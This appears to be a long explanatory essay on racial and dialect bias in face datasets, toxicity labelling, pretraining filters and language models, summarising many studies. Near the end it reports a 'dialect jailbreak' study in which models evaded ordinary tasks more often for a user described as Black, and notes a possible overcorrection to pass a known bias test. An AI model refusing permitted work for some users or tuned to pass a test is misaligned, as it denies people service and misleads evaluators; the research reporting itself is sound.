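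The classifiers often matched the labels in datasets they weren't trained on. The one trained on FairFace matched 85.7% of the labels in its own dataset and an average of 81.0% in the others. The one trained on BFW, which has many photos of only 800 people, matched 90.3% of BFW's labels but 64.1% of FairFace's.

A classifier might fail on another dataset merely because it has never seen similar faces. To check this, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. In all but one dataset, these classifiers agreed with one another modestly more than the four classifiers trained on full datasets did, despite having far less data. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets follow conflicting rules. However, photos within a dataset also tend to share a source and a style, which could make classifiers trained on them agree for reasons unrelated to race.

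They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which discounts agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the share of pairs of classifiers that agree, and *P*ₑ is the share that would agree by chance. If *P* is 0.85 and *P*ₑ is 0.25, κ is 0.6/0.75, or 0.8. Average agreement was highest for faces labelled Black (0.78) and lowest for those labelled white (0.62).

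Khan and Fu suspect that classifiers agree so often on who is "Black" because the category is narrow. They collected faces from eight ethnic groups and found that classifiers agreed almost perfectly on the race of Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94), but much less on that of Filipinos (0.47) and Sardinians (0.49). Agreement was far higher for Gambians (0.89) than for Ethiopians (0.58), and lowest for the Baloch, a people of western South Asia (0.35). Each group had only 27 to 49 hand-picked photos, so the exact values mean little, but the spread is wide.

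They explain the result for Ethiopians by suggesting that the datasets draw heavily on pictures from the United States, where most people of African descent have West or Central African ancestry. They didn't trace where the pictures came from, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, it supports a particular form of the dominance claim, because "Black" in these datasets would mean roughly the people Americans are used to calling Black. Balancing a dataset by race would not correct this, because it could contain equal numbers of pictures under all four labels and still include no Ethiopians.

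### Race as a status

In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2018) argue that race is a status institutions assign to people, only partly on the basis of appearance. On this view, a better set of photos would not settle what someone's race is. Two American citizenship cases illustrate the argument, because the test of race changed between them but both men were ruled ineligible. In 1922 Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man, was refused citizenship because he was not "Caucasian". A year later Bhagat Singh Thind, who came from Punjab, lost his case because he was not white, although the court accepted that he was Caucasian.

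If race is a status, a race label records that somebody assigned that status at some time for some purpose. Benthall and Haynes want datasets to note who assigned it, when and in what circumstances. Even famous studies lack this information. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. ProPublica got its data on the defendants' race from a Florida sheriff's office. One of the ProPublica journalists told Hanna, Denton and colleagues that he did not know how the office had decided each defendant's race (*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, 2019).

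Hanna and colleagues add that "race" covers several things that can differ for one person. These include the race people identify with, the box they tick on a form, the race others take them to be, and physical features such as skin colour. Each suits different questions. The race that strangers see is the right measure for studying discrimination in shops, while the box ticked on a form suits disease statistics. By this standard, the labels in face datasets can be useful as records of observed race, but researchers go wrong when they treat observed race as a fact about the person that holds for every purpose.

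### Keeping the categories or dropping them

Most tests of fairness need group labels. One common test, demographic parity, requires that a system give a favourable result equally often in two groups: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1), where *Ŷ* is the system's decision and *A* is the group. Nobody can calculate either side without knowing *A*. Leaving race out of a system's inputs, as COMPAS did, does not prevent discrimination, because other information stands in for race. People who would keep the categories find this decisive, since discrimination continues whether or not anyone records it. Buolamwini and Gebru also needed labels for gender and skin to find what they did.

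The case against using these labels is that each use makes the categories look more like natural facts. Benthall and Haynes hold that racial categories inherently rank people, so using them "fairly" still reinforces them, and the philosopher Gordon Hull argues that taxonomies of this kind are themselves unjust. Scheuerman and colleagues point to a more immediate danger in China, where the authorities have used face analysis trained to pick out people who look like Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Greater accuracy would make that worse because the harm comes from what the state does to people who fit the category, as it did for most people under apartheid.

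Benthall and Haynes propose a way to apply fairness corrections without anyone naming a race. A program would take data on people's appearance, class and origins, add it up for each neighbourhood, and find the combination of traits that differs most between neighbourhoods. It would then group people by that combination and apply the corrections to those groups. The groups would follow actual segregation and could change as a city does. But if neighbourhoods differ mostly by wealth, the method might separate rich from poor and miss race.

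Hanna and colleagues agree with much of this account of the problem but disagree with the proposed solution. They argue that race affects people because others believe in it, so a substitute may fail to measure the effects of those beliefs. Groups derived from housing may make little sense in courts or schools. People would probably interpret the new groups as races anyway, as many customers of genetic testing companies do with their ancestry results. Hanna and colleagues would keep racial categories and require researchers to justify which ones they use and how they measured them.

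Separating testing from use resolves part of the dilemma. A company can use race labels to check whether its face recognition fails more often for some groups and still sell a product that never outputs a race. But someone must still choose the categories for the test, and it won't measure error rates for groups left off the list.

### What the law allows

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to sort individuals by inferred race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The Act also lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, including ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

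The EU AI Act's ban on certain kinds of biometric categorisation does not cover gender. The Act's annex treats biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes" as high-risk. That would seem to include gender, but an explanatory passage ties the phrase to a list in EU data protection law that leaves gender out. Anyone operating a biometric categorisation system must in most cases tell the people exposed to it. Depending on how regulators read the annex, a shop in the EU could therefore still sort its customers into men and women by their faces if it put up a notice.

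*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, describes a shift in who decides what counts as race in the United States. Courts and juries used to decide which features were linked closely enough to race for discrimination law to apply. Companies that build and use algorithms now make many of these decisions, with little legal oversight.

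## How text is labelled toxic or good enough to train on

Websites use classifiers to remove abusive posts, and AI developers use them to choose text for pretraining. Usually, annotators first read posts and mark each one as toxic or not. The makers of the dataset merge several annotators' marks into a single label for each post, and a classifier learns to predict that label from the words. A website can then delete posts that score above a threshold, and a developer can drop them from the training text or rank them below others.

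### What a majority vote leaves out

Suppose four fifths of the available annotators belong to group A, whose members call a certain post toxic with probability 0.7. The other fifth belong to group B and call it toxic with probability 0.1. An annotator picked at random then calls it toxic with probability

*p* = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58

If five randomly picked annotators vote, the chance of at least three "toxic" votes is

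10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ ≈ 0.65

Five annotators from group B would reach a toxic majority only about 1% of the time. Hiring more annotators at random from the whole pool widens the gap with group B. With 101 of them, the majority labels the text toxic about 95% of the time, because a larger vote more reliably matches the view of more than half the pool. The final label doesn't record that the vote was split or which groups disagreed.

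Whether outvoting group B is a mistake depends on who its members are. Their reading would seem to matter most if the post was written by and for them, but not if they are people who enjoy that kind of abuse. The vote count would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing who the annotators were. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found 48 that settled disagreements by simple majority and nine that discarded disputed posts. More than half of the datasets came with no information about who their annotators were.

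People who label text often disagree. HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 posts, each of which three crowd workers labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* that the workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, 42.6% of the disputed posts were split between "hate speech" and "offensive". The workers also highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58.2% of the pairs split between these two labels, more than half of the words highlighted by either worker were highlighted by both. These workers seem to have noticed the same things but disagreed about when offensive language becomes hate speech.

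A standard classifier trained on the majority labels matched them on 80.1% of the unanimous posts and 57.9% of the disputed ones. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since a two-to-one vote might have gone the other way with different workers. The classifier's confidence is more worrying, since it averaged 71% on the posts it got wrong at the hate/offensive boundary. But the paper's title goes further than its data, because HateXplain has no information on the workers' backgrounds and the outvoted worker may not belong to any social minority.

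### How "gay" became a sign of abuse

A classifier can learn a hostile association even if annotators label every post correctly. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, reported an early case from Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company. They trained classifiers on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. The first versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

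The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test sample, then about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). A classifier that relies heavily on single words will treat such a word as strong evidence of abuse. This can happen even if none of the raters thought badly of gay people. The association came from people who used the word as an insult. They are not obviously a powerful group, so the case fits the standpoint claim better than the dominance claim.

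Dixon and colleagues also distinguish a biased score from an unfair result. If a website deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, people who write about being gay lose their comments. If it uses the scores to decide which comments its moderators check first, the same people's comments may be published sooner than everyone else's.

### Dialect and the people who judge it

African American English is a rule-governed variety of English associated with Black Americans, though not all of them use it and some other people do. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two sets of tweets labelled by crowd workers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a program trained on 60 million tweets, their locations and census data on race. The more likely a tweet was to be in African American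 English, the more often workers had labelled it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the smaller set) or abusive (0.35 in the larger).

Those correlations could partly reflect how the tweets were collected, since the smaller set came from a search for terms in a hate speech database. The classifiers' errors are harder to explain that way. Even by the workers' own labels, a classifier trained on the smaller set was harsher on African American English. It flagged as offensive 46.3% of the tweets in that dialect that the workers had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in English typical of white users. It also passed 7.9% of the hateful or offensive white-aligned tweets as harmless, compared with 1.1% of those in African American English.

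The researchers then asked new workers about 1,351 tweets. Workers who saw only the text said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% among workers who were told the likely dialect, and to 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. About three quarters of the workers who gave their race were white, and some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that the label depends on what annotators know about the author, but it does not show which rating is right.

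*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined how annotators' beliefs relate to their ratings. In the study, 641 Americans rated 15 hand-picked posts and answered questions about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate posts hostile to Black people as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). They tended to rate posts in African American English as slightly more racist (a correlation of 0.09), but no belief significantly predicted how offensive people found those posts.

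A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, did find that conservatives rated African American English as more offensive and more racist. Neither study found that Black and white annotators rated the dialect differently. Recruiting more Black annotators might therefore do little to improve these labels unless the recruits also differ in outlook or know more about the dialect.

### Whether group members agree

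The classifiers in those studies are now obsolete, but raters still disagree in recent work. For *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 US residents rated posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Half of the ratings for each post came from members of the group it was about. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders were usually harsher, but they more often missed harm in posts about Asian people.

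Existing moderation tools matched the group members' verdicts 63.6% of the time on average. A tool that never labelled anything toxic would have done nearly as well, because about 60% of the posts counted as harmless. The posts came from a language model rather than real users, so the tools may do better on ordinary abuse.

Treating group members' ratings as correct assumes that the members agree. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested this with slurs that some Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women have reclaimed for use among themselves. Annotators from each community judged 100 posts containing a slur aimed at that community. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against gay men and 0.06 for the one against Black people.

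The study had only 21 participants, all recruited through networks for AI researchers, so these values are weak evidence about the wider communities. Still, if group B in the worked example were a real community, its average of 0.1 could hide members who find the post vile. The study also compared the annotators' judgments with scores from Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity scoring service. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the judgments annotators made when they imagined an outsider had written the post. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, documents some newer datasets that record each annotator's background. Methods that keep disagreement in the data build on such records.

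### Word blocklists

The simplest way to filter training text is to delete every document that contains a forbidden word. C4, a large collection of English web text released in 2020, was filtered this way. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined the deleted documents. The list of forbidden words was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words, and it included "sex" and several slurs, some of them reclaimed.

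The blocklist cut C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. The deleted documents therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. This difference is to be expected, because the rule deletes a whole document for a single listed word, and a long medical article has many more chances to contain one than a short advert.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Largely sexual clusters held only 31% of the documents, and others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The list also removed 42% of the documents that a dialect detector classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those classed as white-aligned English. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be deleted. The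 researchers read samples of 50 deleted documents and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the deletions in these samples were therefore correct, but the list also removed many documents that discussed subjects such as same-sex marriage.

Later developers have used less crude lists. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that blocked 4.6 million web domains and scored the words in each page's address. This approach can exclude a pornographic site without deleting every page that mentions sex.

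### Quality classifiers

Developers also want text that is well written and informative, and some train a classifier to find it. OpenAI did this for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The classifier learned to distinguish trusted sources, such as Wikipedia and books, from random web pages. It added up a learned weight for each word or phrase in a document and converted the sum into a probability that the document came from the trusted sources. This probability measures how closely a document resembles those sources, though developers call it "quality".

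Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt OpenAI's quality filter from the company's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. They compared each newspaper's average score with census data on the area around the school. Newspapers from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, as did those from larger schools.

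These effects were modest. With the other factors held equal, doubling local home values was associated with a score one percentage point higher, as was a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. A school in an entirely urban county scored about seven points above one in an entirely rural county. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones. Scores differed much more by subject matter, with an opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points above one about food.

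The study gives the dominance claim some support, because it measures wealth and education independently of the filter. But the filter had no information about who was rich. It favoured topics and styles common in its trusted sources, and pupils in richer areas used these somewhat more.

### How much dialect is in the training text

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open collections of training data for African American English, using the same kind of dialect detector as Dodge and colleagues. Reports that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in large training collections come from this study. The low figure is for RedPajama and the high one is for its successor, RedPajama-v2, which has had relatively little filtering. The range excludes FineWeb-Edu, a collection restricted to educational pages, where the share was 0.0009%.

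These numbers are rough because the detector was trained on tweets and often fails on web pages. Three native speakers of African American English checked a sample of the C4 texts it flagged. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts the detector gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those it rated above 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The speakers also judged that 51% of the texts with features of the dialect were probably not written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media, including one that urged readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below."

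It is also hard to say how much of C4 should be in African American English. Deas and colleagues compare the dialect's share with the US population, but many of its speakers write in mainstream English online, so even an unfiltered collection would contain less of the dialect than the population speaks. The blocklist explains only a small part of the shortage, since without it the dialect's share rises from 0.07% to 0.11%.

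Some African American English may be lost earlier, when pages are checked for language. C4 kept only pages that a language detector rated at least 99% likely to be English, and *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) cites evidence that such detectors are more likely to mistake the dialect for another language. The 42% that Dodge and colleagues measured would not include pages lost this way, because both versions of C4 they compared had already passed the language check.

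### Languages that are nearly absent

Whole languages are missing too. In *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, Khanna and Li (2025) scored 7,613 languages on their strength among speakers and their presence online, including in web archives, Wikipedia and AI datasets. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but a minimal presence on the platforms that supply training text, while Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, has a disproportionately large presence.

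They classify 27% of all languages, roughly 2,000, as "Invisible Giants", strong among speakers but weak online, and say these languages have "millions of speakers". Their method doesn't support that description. A language counts as strong if it is above the median on a score that combines its number of speakers with how reliably parents pass it on to their children, so a small language can qualify if it is passed on reliably. The contrast between Javanese and Icelandic doesn't depend on this classification.

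Khanna and Li attribute the pattern to colonial rule, noting that the neglected languages are concentrated in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and the Indigenous Americas. That history probably matters, but they can't use their data to separate its effect from those of present-day income, internet access, or people's habit of speaking one language at home and writing another online. English-speaking countries are also unevenly represented. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 51.3% of C4's pages were hosted in the United States, and that Nigeria, despite its tens of millions of English speakers, hosted 0.03% as many pages as the United States. Websites often use servers abroad, so the gap in authorship is probably smaller.

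### The case for filtering

Developers have good reasons to filter. Much of the web is duplicated notices, computer code, spam, pornography and hate speech, and C4's other cleaning rules removed nearly two thirds of the English pages before the blocklist was applied. The blocklist also partly worked, since the native speakers who worked with Deas and colleagues found inappropriate or stereotyped passages more often in the version of C4 without it. Much online abuse targets minorities, so removing it can protect the same people whose harmless writing the filters delete.

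This defence works only if filters can't catch the abuse without also catching harmless text. Dixon and colleagues retrained their classifier with 4,620 added passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected identity words innocently. The differences in false positive rates between identity words shrank by 29%, and the classifier still separated toxic from harmless as well as before on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages did not help. So a fault in the training data, rather than the need to catch abuse, caused at least part of the high scores for harmless comments.

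The loss of medical and legal pages from C4 is also evidence against its blocklist, since blocking a list of pornographic sites instead would have kept most of those pages. The 42% figure for African American English is weaker evidence, because it doesn't separate abusive or sexual documents from harmless ones.

GPT-3's quality filter is hard to defend as a measure of accuracy or good writing. Gururangan and colleagues found that it scored unreliable news outlets as highly as reliable ones, and scored fan fiction higher than poetry and plays that had won Pulitzer Prizes. Its scores barely correlated with examiners' marks on English essays. The researchers also cite a 2021 study in which using the filter aggressively made models worse at later tasks, which weakens the argument that the filter only has to produce a better model.

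The defence is most persuasive against a finding about more recent filters. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters on web pages in African American English and in white mainstream English, and 13 gave the mainstream pages higher scores. But they chose pages to which the dialect detector gave a probability of at least 0.8, and native speakers had found African American English in fewer than a third of the C4 texts in that range. Some of the filters may just have been rejecting lists of search terms. Deas and colleagues also could not test the filters behind closed models such as GPT-4o. A fairer test would use passages with the same meaning in both dialects. Researchers have already used this method to test whether finished language models stereotype speakers.

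## How language models judge speakers by dialect

Sociolinguists have long measured attitudes to dialects by asking people to judge recordings. In a matched-guise experiment, listeners hear speech in two languages or dialects and rate the speaker's character. Ideally, the same person gives the same message in both. If only the dialect changes, it must account for any difference in the ratings. Listeners can often tell that speakers of African American English are Black, and they apply racial stereotypes to them even when nobody has mentioned race. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which listeners found a Black speaker giving an alibi more criminal and less trustworthy in African American English than in standard American English.

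Hofmann and colleagues adapted the method to language models and called it matched guise probing. They put a tweet into an unfinished sentence, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and recorded the probability the model gave to each adjective on a list as the next word. Then they did the same with a standard English version of the tweet. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The score for a trait *x* is an average over *n* pairs:

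*q*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ log [*p*(*x* | *a*ᵢ) / *p*(*x* | *s*ᵢ)]

Here *a*ᵢ is the prompt with the African American English text of pair *i*, and *s*ᵢ is the prompt with the standard English text. If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.02 after *a*ᵢ and 0.01 after *s*ᵢ, the pair contributes log 2, or 0.69. A pair with the probabilities reversed contributes −0.69 and cancels it out. A positive average means the model links the trait more strongly with African American English.

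The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so 0.0002 and 0.0001 also give 0.69, although the model would then hardly ever write "lazy" after either text. A high score shows that the model treats the dialects differently, but it doesn't measure how often a user would notice.

### What the first study found

Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard English. They added a set of unpaired tweets because real job applicants' posts would differ in content as well as dialect. They tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All five are now obsolete, so the results are best read as evidence about past models.

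The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies begun in 1933 in which Americans picked the five words from a list that best described an ethnic group. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked five adjectives most strongly with African American English, and three of them ("ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid") were also among the top five for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' stereotypes were more negative than any recorded in people. The comparison is loose because the participants described a named group, while the models completed sentences about whoever wrote a given tweet.

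When the prompt named Black people instead of quoting a tweet, the newer models produced favorable adjectives. The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) lists GPT-4's top adjectives for African Americans as "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Hofmann and colleagues call the first kind of stereotype overt and the second covert. But GPT-2, the oldest of the five models, had "dirty" and "suspicious" at the top of its overt list.

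Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback, to see what post-training had changed. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the overt adjectives improved significantly, to 1.05, while the covert ones went from −1.15 to −1.03, not a significant change. The researchers also write that models trained on feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but they found no significant difference in its strength when they tested for one. The gap between overt and covert stereotypes grew because the overt ones improved. Model size had a clearer effect. Larger models were better at processing African American English and showed less overt prejudice, but more covert prejudice.

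The researchers then scored 84 occupations as they had the adjectives. The average score was −0.046, so a typical job was about 4.5% less probable after a text in African American English. Psychologist, professor and economist had the weakest links with the dialect, while cook, soldier and guard had some of the strongest. The scores explained 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

In two mock trials, the only evidence was a tweet presented as the defendant's statement, so that the researchers could isolate the effect of dialect. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants whose tweets were in African American English and 62.1% of those whose tweets were in standard English. When the models were told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of the African American English cases and 22.8% of the standard English cases. The researchers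 determined each decision by comparing the probabilities of two words, such as "convicted" and "acquitted", after correcting for how probable each was without a tweet. The percentages therefore show the direction of the effect but don't predict how a model would decide when given a real case file.

### Newer models

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 later models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts, each in both dialects. On average, they were 77 percentage points less likely to call the African American English version professional in tone, 69 points less likely to call its writer educated, and 31 points less likely to call the writer hireable. All 19 models rated the African American English versions lower on these three questions,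 and 16 also rated the writer less intelligent.

A model that answers "no" on professional tone may be correctly describing a convention, since many American employers expect standard English at work. But the convention belongs to the people who do the hiring, which fits the claim that model outputs encode dominant worldviews. The lower ratings for intelligence are harder to excuse, since both versions have the same content.

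In a separate experiment with names, every model rated people with Black names slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average. Törnberg suspects that developers trained their models to pass the best-known test of racial bias in hiring and overcorrected. A company that checked its hiring software only with names could conclude that the software favoured Black applicants.

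Törnberg used only 35 texts and constructed them by applying dialect features from a published inventory, such as "gon'" to mark the future. The texts may contain more of these features than people normally use. Hofmann and colleagues found that a higher density of such features produced stronger stereotypes, so the gaps may be smaller for everyday writing.

### Rating two people side by side

An employer who asks a model to rank applicants has it compare them directly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested whether direct comparison affects dialect bias. They asked three models to rate each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, which form six sets of opposites such as politeness and rudeness. The models rated the two tweets in a pair separately in one condition and together in the other.

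The researchers measured the gaps with Cohen's *d*, which divides the average difference between the two scores in a pair by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the versions were rated separately, all three models rated the standard versions as more articulate, with *d* between about 0.59 and 0.69, while the gap for determination stayed below 0.2. When the versions were rated side by side, DeepSeek-V3's *d* values were 52% higher on average, and determination was the only trait without a sizeable gap.

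The table gives average side-by-side ratings for six of the traits, with standard English first and African American English second. GPT-4.0-mini is the paper's name for a small OpenAI model.

| Trait | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.0-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 3.84 / 3.03 | 3.51 / 2.87 | 3.31 / 1.83 |
| Intelligence | 3.01 / 2.61 | 3.13 / 2.82 | 2.89 / 2.30 |
| Politeness | 3.75 / 3.15 | 3.26 / 2.64 | 2.83 / 2.26 |
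| Determination | 3.01 / 2.79 | 3.48 / 3.20 | 3.03 / 3.00 |
| Laziness | 1.43 / 1.72 | 1.76 / 2.14 | 2.12 / 3.02 |
| Incoherence | 1.93 / 3.14 | 2.80 / 2.22 | 1.84 / 3.24 |

Across all 12 traits and three models, 35 of the 36 comparisons favoured standard English. The exception is GPT-4.0-mini's rating for incoherence.

It is less certain that the comparison itself widened the gaps. The prompt for separate ratings was about a tweet's content, but the side-by-side prompt required scores under the headings "Person 1" and "Person 2", which may have led the models to judge character. Llama-3.1-8B also refused about 40% of the separate requests and only 11% of the paired ones, so its two sets of results cover different tweets. Two other versions of Llama were biased in the same direction as the first, but side-by-side rating did not consistently increase their bias. The results for DeepSeek-V3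 most clearly support the claim in the paper's title.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning it to give both versions of a tweet the scores it had originally given the standard version. When the model rated the versions separately, the gap between their scores shrank for about half of the traits, including laziness and incoherence, but grew for others, including intelligence and articulation. When it rated them side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The paper's summaries are more favourable than its detailed results and differ from them on which traits improved. Telling the model to ignore dialect also reduced some gaps, but less reliably.

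### Naming the dialect or the race

In another condition, Kondapally and colleagues told the models which dialect each tweet was in. This widened the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini when the models compared tweets side by side. When the models rated tweets separately, it slightly reduced the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers say the increase contradicts the earlier finding that overt stereotypes are milder than covert ones.

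However, Hofmann and colleagues named a race without showing the model a tweet, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect alongside a tweet written in it. A model could have learned to describe Black people favorably and still treat African American English as bad English.

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann et al., 2025) found similar bias in German. It compared standard German with seven regional dialects, including Bavarian. Every model tested linked dialect speakers with negative adjectives, and the bias increased more when the prompt named the dialect than when it used the dialect. So models can penalize a dialect even when it does not mark its speakers as a racial minority. Low prestige probably explains only part of the bias against African American English, however. Hofmann and colleagues ran tests with Appalachian English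 and with deliberately garbled text, and concluded that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not explain the stereotypes they had found.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, propose an explanation for the gap between overt and covert bias. They found that when a prompt was ambiguous, aligned models represented race less in their early layers than unaligned models did. As a result, the safeguards from alignment training may not be triggered. Strengthening the models' representation of race reduced their bias. The study tested word associations, not dialect, so it is only indirect evidence about how models treat African American English.

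*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested how models treat the user, whereas the experiments above tested how they judge someone else. Two open models completed sentences from Wikipedia on politics, religion, race and gender. Some prompts described the user as a Black, white or Singaporean man. Others omitted the description and gave the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. One of the models, Gemma-3-12B, refused 7.5 percentage points more often when the user was described as a Black man than as a white man. Refusals were rare when the instruction was in African American English with no description, which Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak".

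Only 38 of the study's 1,743 refusals were outright, and the rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt. Gemma evaded the task 630 times for the user described as Black, 116 times when the instruction was in African American English, and 95 times when it was in standard English with no description. African American English therefore gave users no advantage over standard English, and a simpler explanation seems to be that most of the drop in evasions came from leaving out the description of the user. Singaporean English did have an advantage, with only 16 evasions. Completions were also very slightly more negative after the instruction in African American English than after the standard one. The study used a single invented sentence for each dialect, and the one in African American English contains the garbled phrase "hit with a me", so the results are weak evidence about how models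 treat real speakers.

### Translations, traits and decisions

Most of this evidence depends on the two versions of each text having the same meaning. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the standard versions of the 2,019 tweets, and they changed more than dialect. In one pair, the worker changed "nite nite" to "Night night" and added the missing full stops. A model such as DeepSeek-V3 might rate the tidier version as more articulate because of its spelling and punctuation. The test with garbled text makes it unlikely that this fully explains the older models' stereotypes, but it could still have contributed to the newer ratings.

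*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a larger collection of 17,479 tweets that a Gemini model translated into standard English. Three native speakers of African American English reviewed 2,000 of the translations, and in 91.3% of cases all three agreed on whether the meaning had been kept. That figure measures agreement between the reviewers, not how often the meaning was kept. It also applies only to machine translations, so it isn't evidence that the crowd workers' pairs are accurate.

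A trait rating is also not a decision. Recruitment software would normally process a CV, which might or might not outweigh the effect of a few dialect features. Kondapally and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings don't translate directly into outcomes. Törnberg's question about hiring is closer to a real decision, but the model still has to answer it from a few lines of text. None of these studies followed real applicants or defendants, so they show a risk of allocative harm but not how often it occurs. They also didn't test the leading models of late 2026.

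### Standard English as the unmarked norm

Standard English works as the norm in these language models, and other varieties as departures from it, even though no one gave the models a label for "normal English". In image datasets and toxic-text labels, by contrast, a critic can point to a written category. Even researchers who study the problem use standard English as their baseline. Hofmann and colleagues treat it as the control condition, and Kondapally and colleagues used its scores as the target for fine-tuning, though they say they don't regard it as a standard of correctness.

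The norm also affects what models write. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports a test of six open models on tweets split into an opening and a continuation. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Across the collection, all six leaned towards continuations in standard English, even after openings in African American English. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" were among the strongest triggers. A model may do this simply because its training text contains little of the dialect, and filters remove some of that. The default could then arise without any negative association with the speakers, but it still replaces their dialect with standard English.

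Preference tuning could strengthen this default. Many developers use a reward model, a program trained on people's choices between answers, to score a language model's output during training. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They then converted the prompts and answers into African American English with a rule-based program and repeated the test. The reward models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. In one case, a reward model scored refusing to reveal a partner's iPhone PIN above giving it away when the exchange was in standard English, but reversed that ranking when it was in the dialect.

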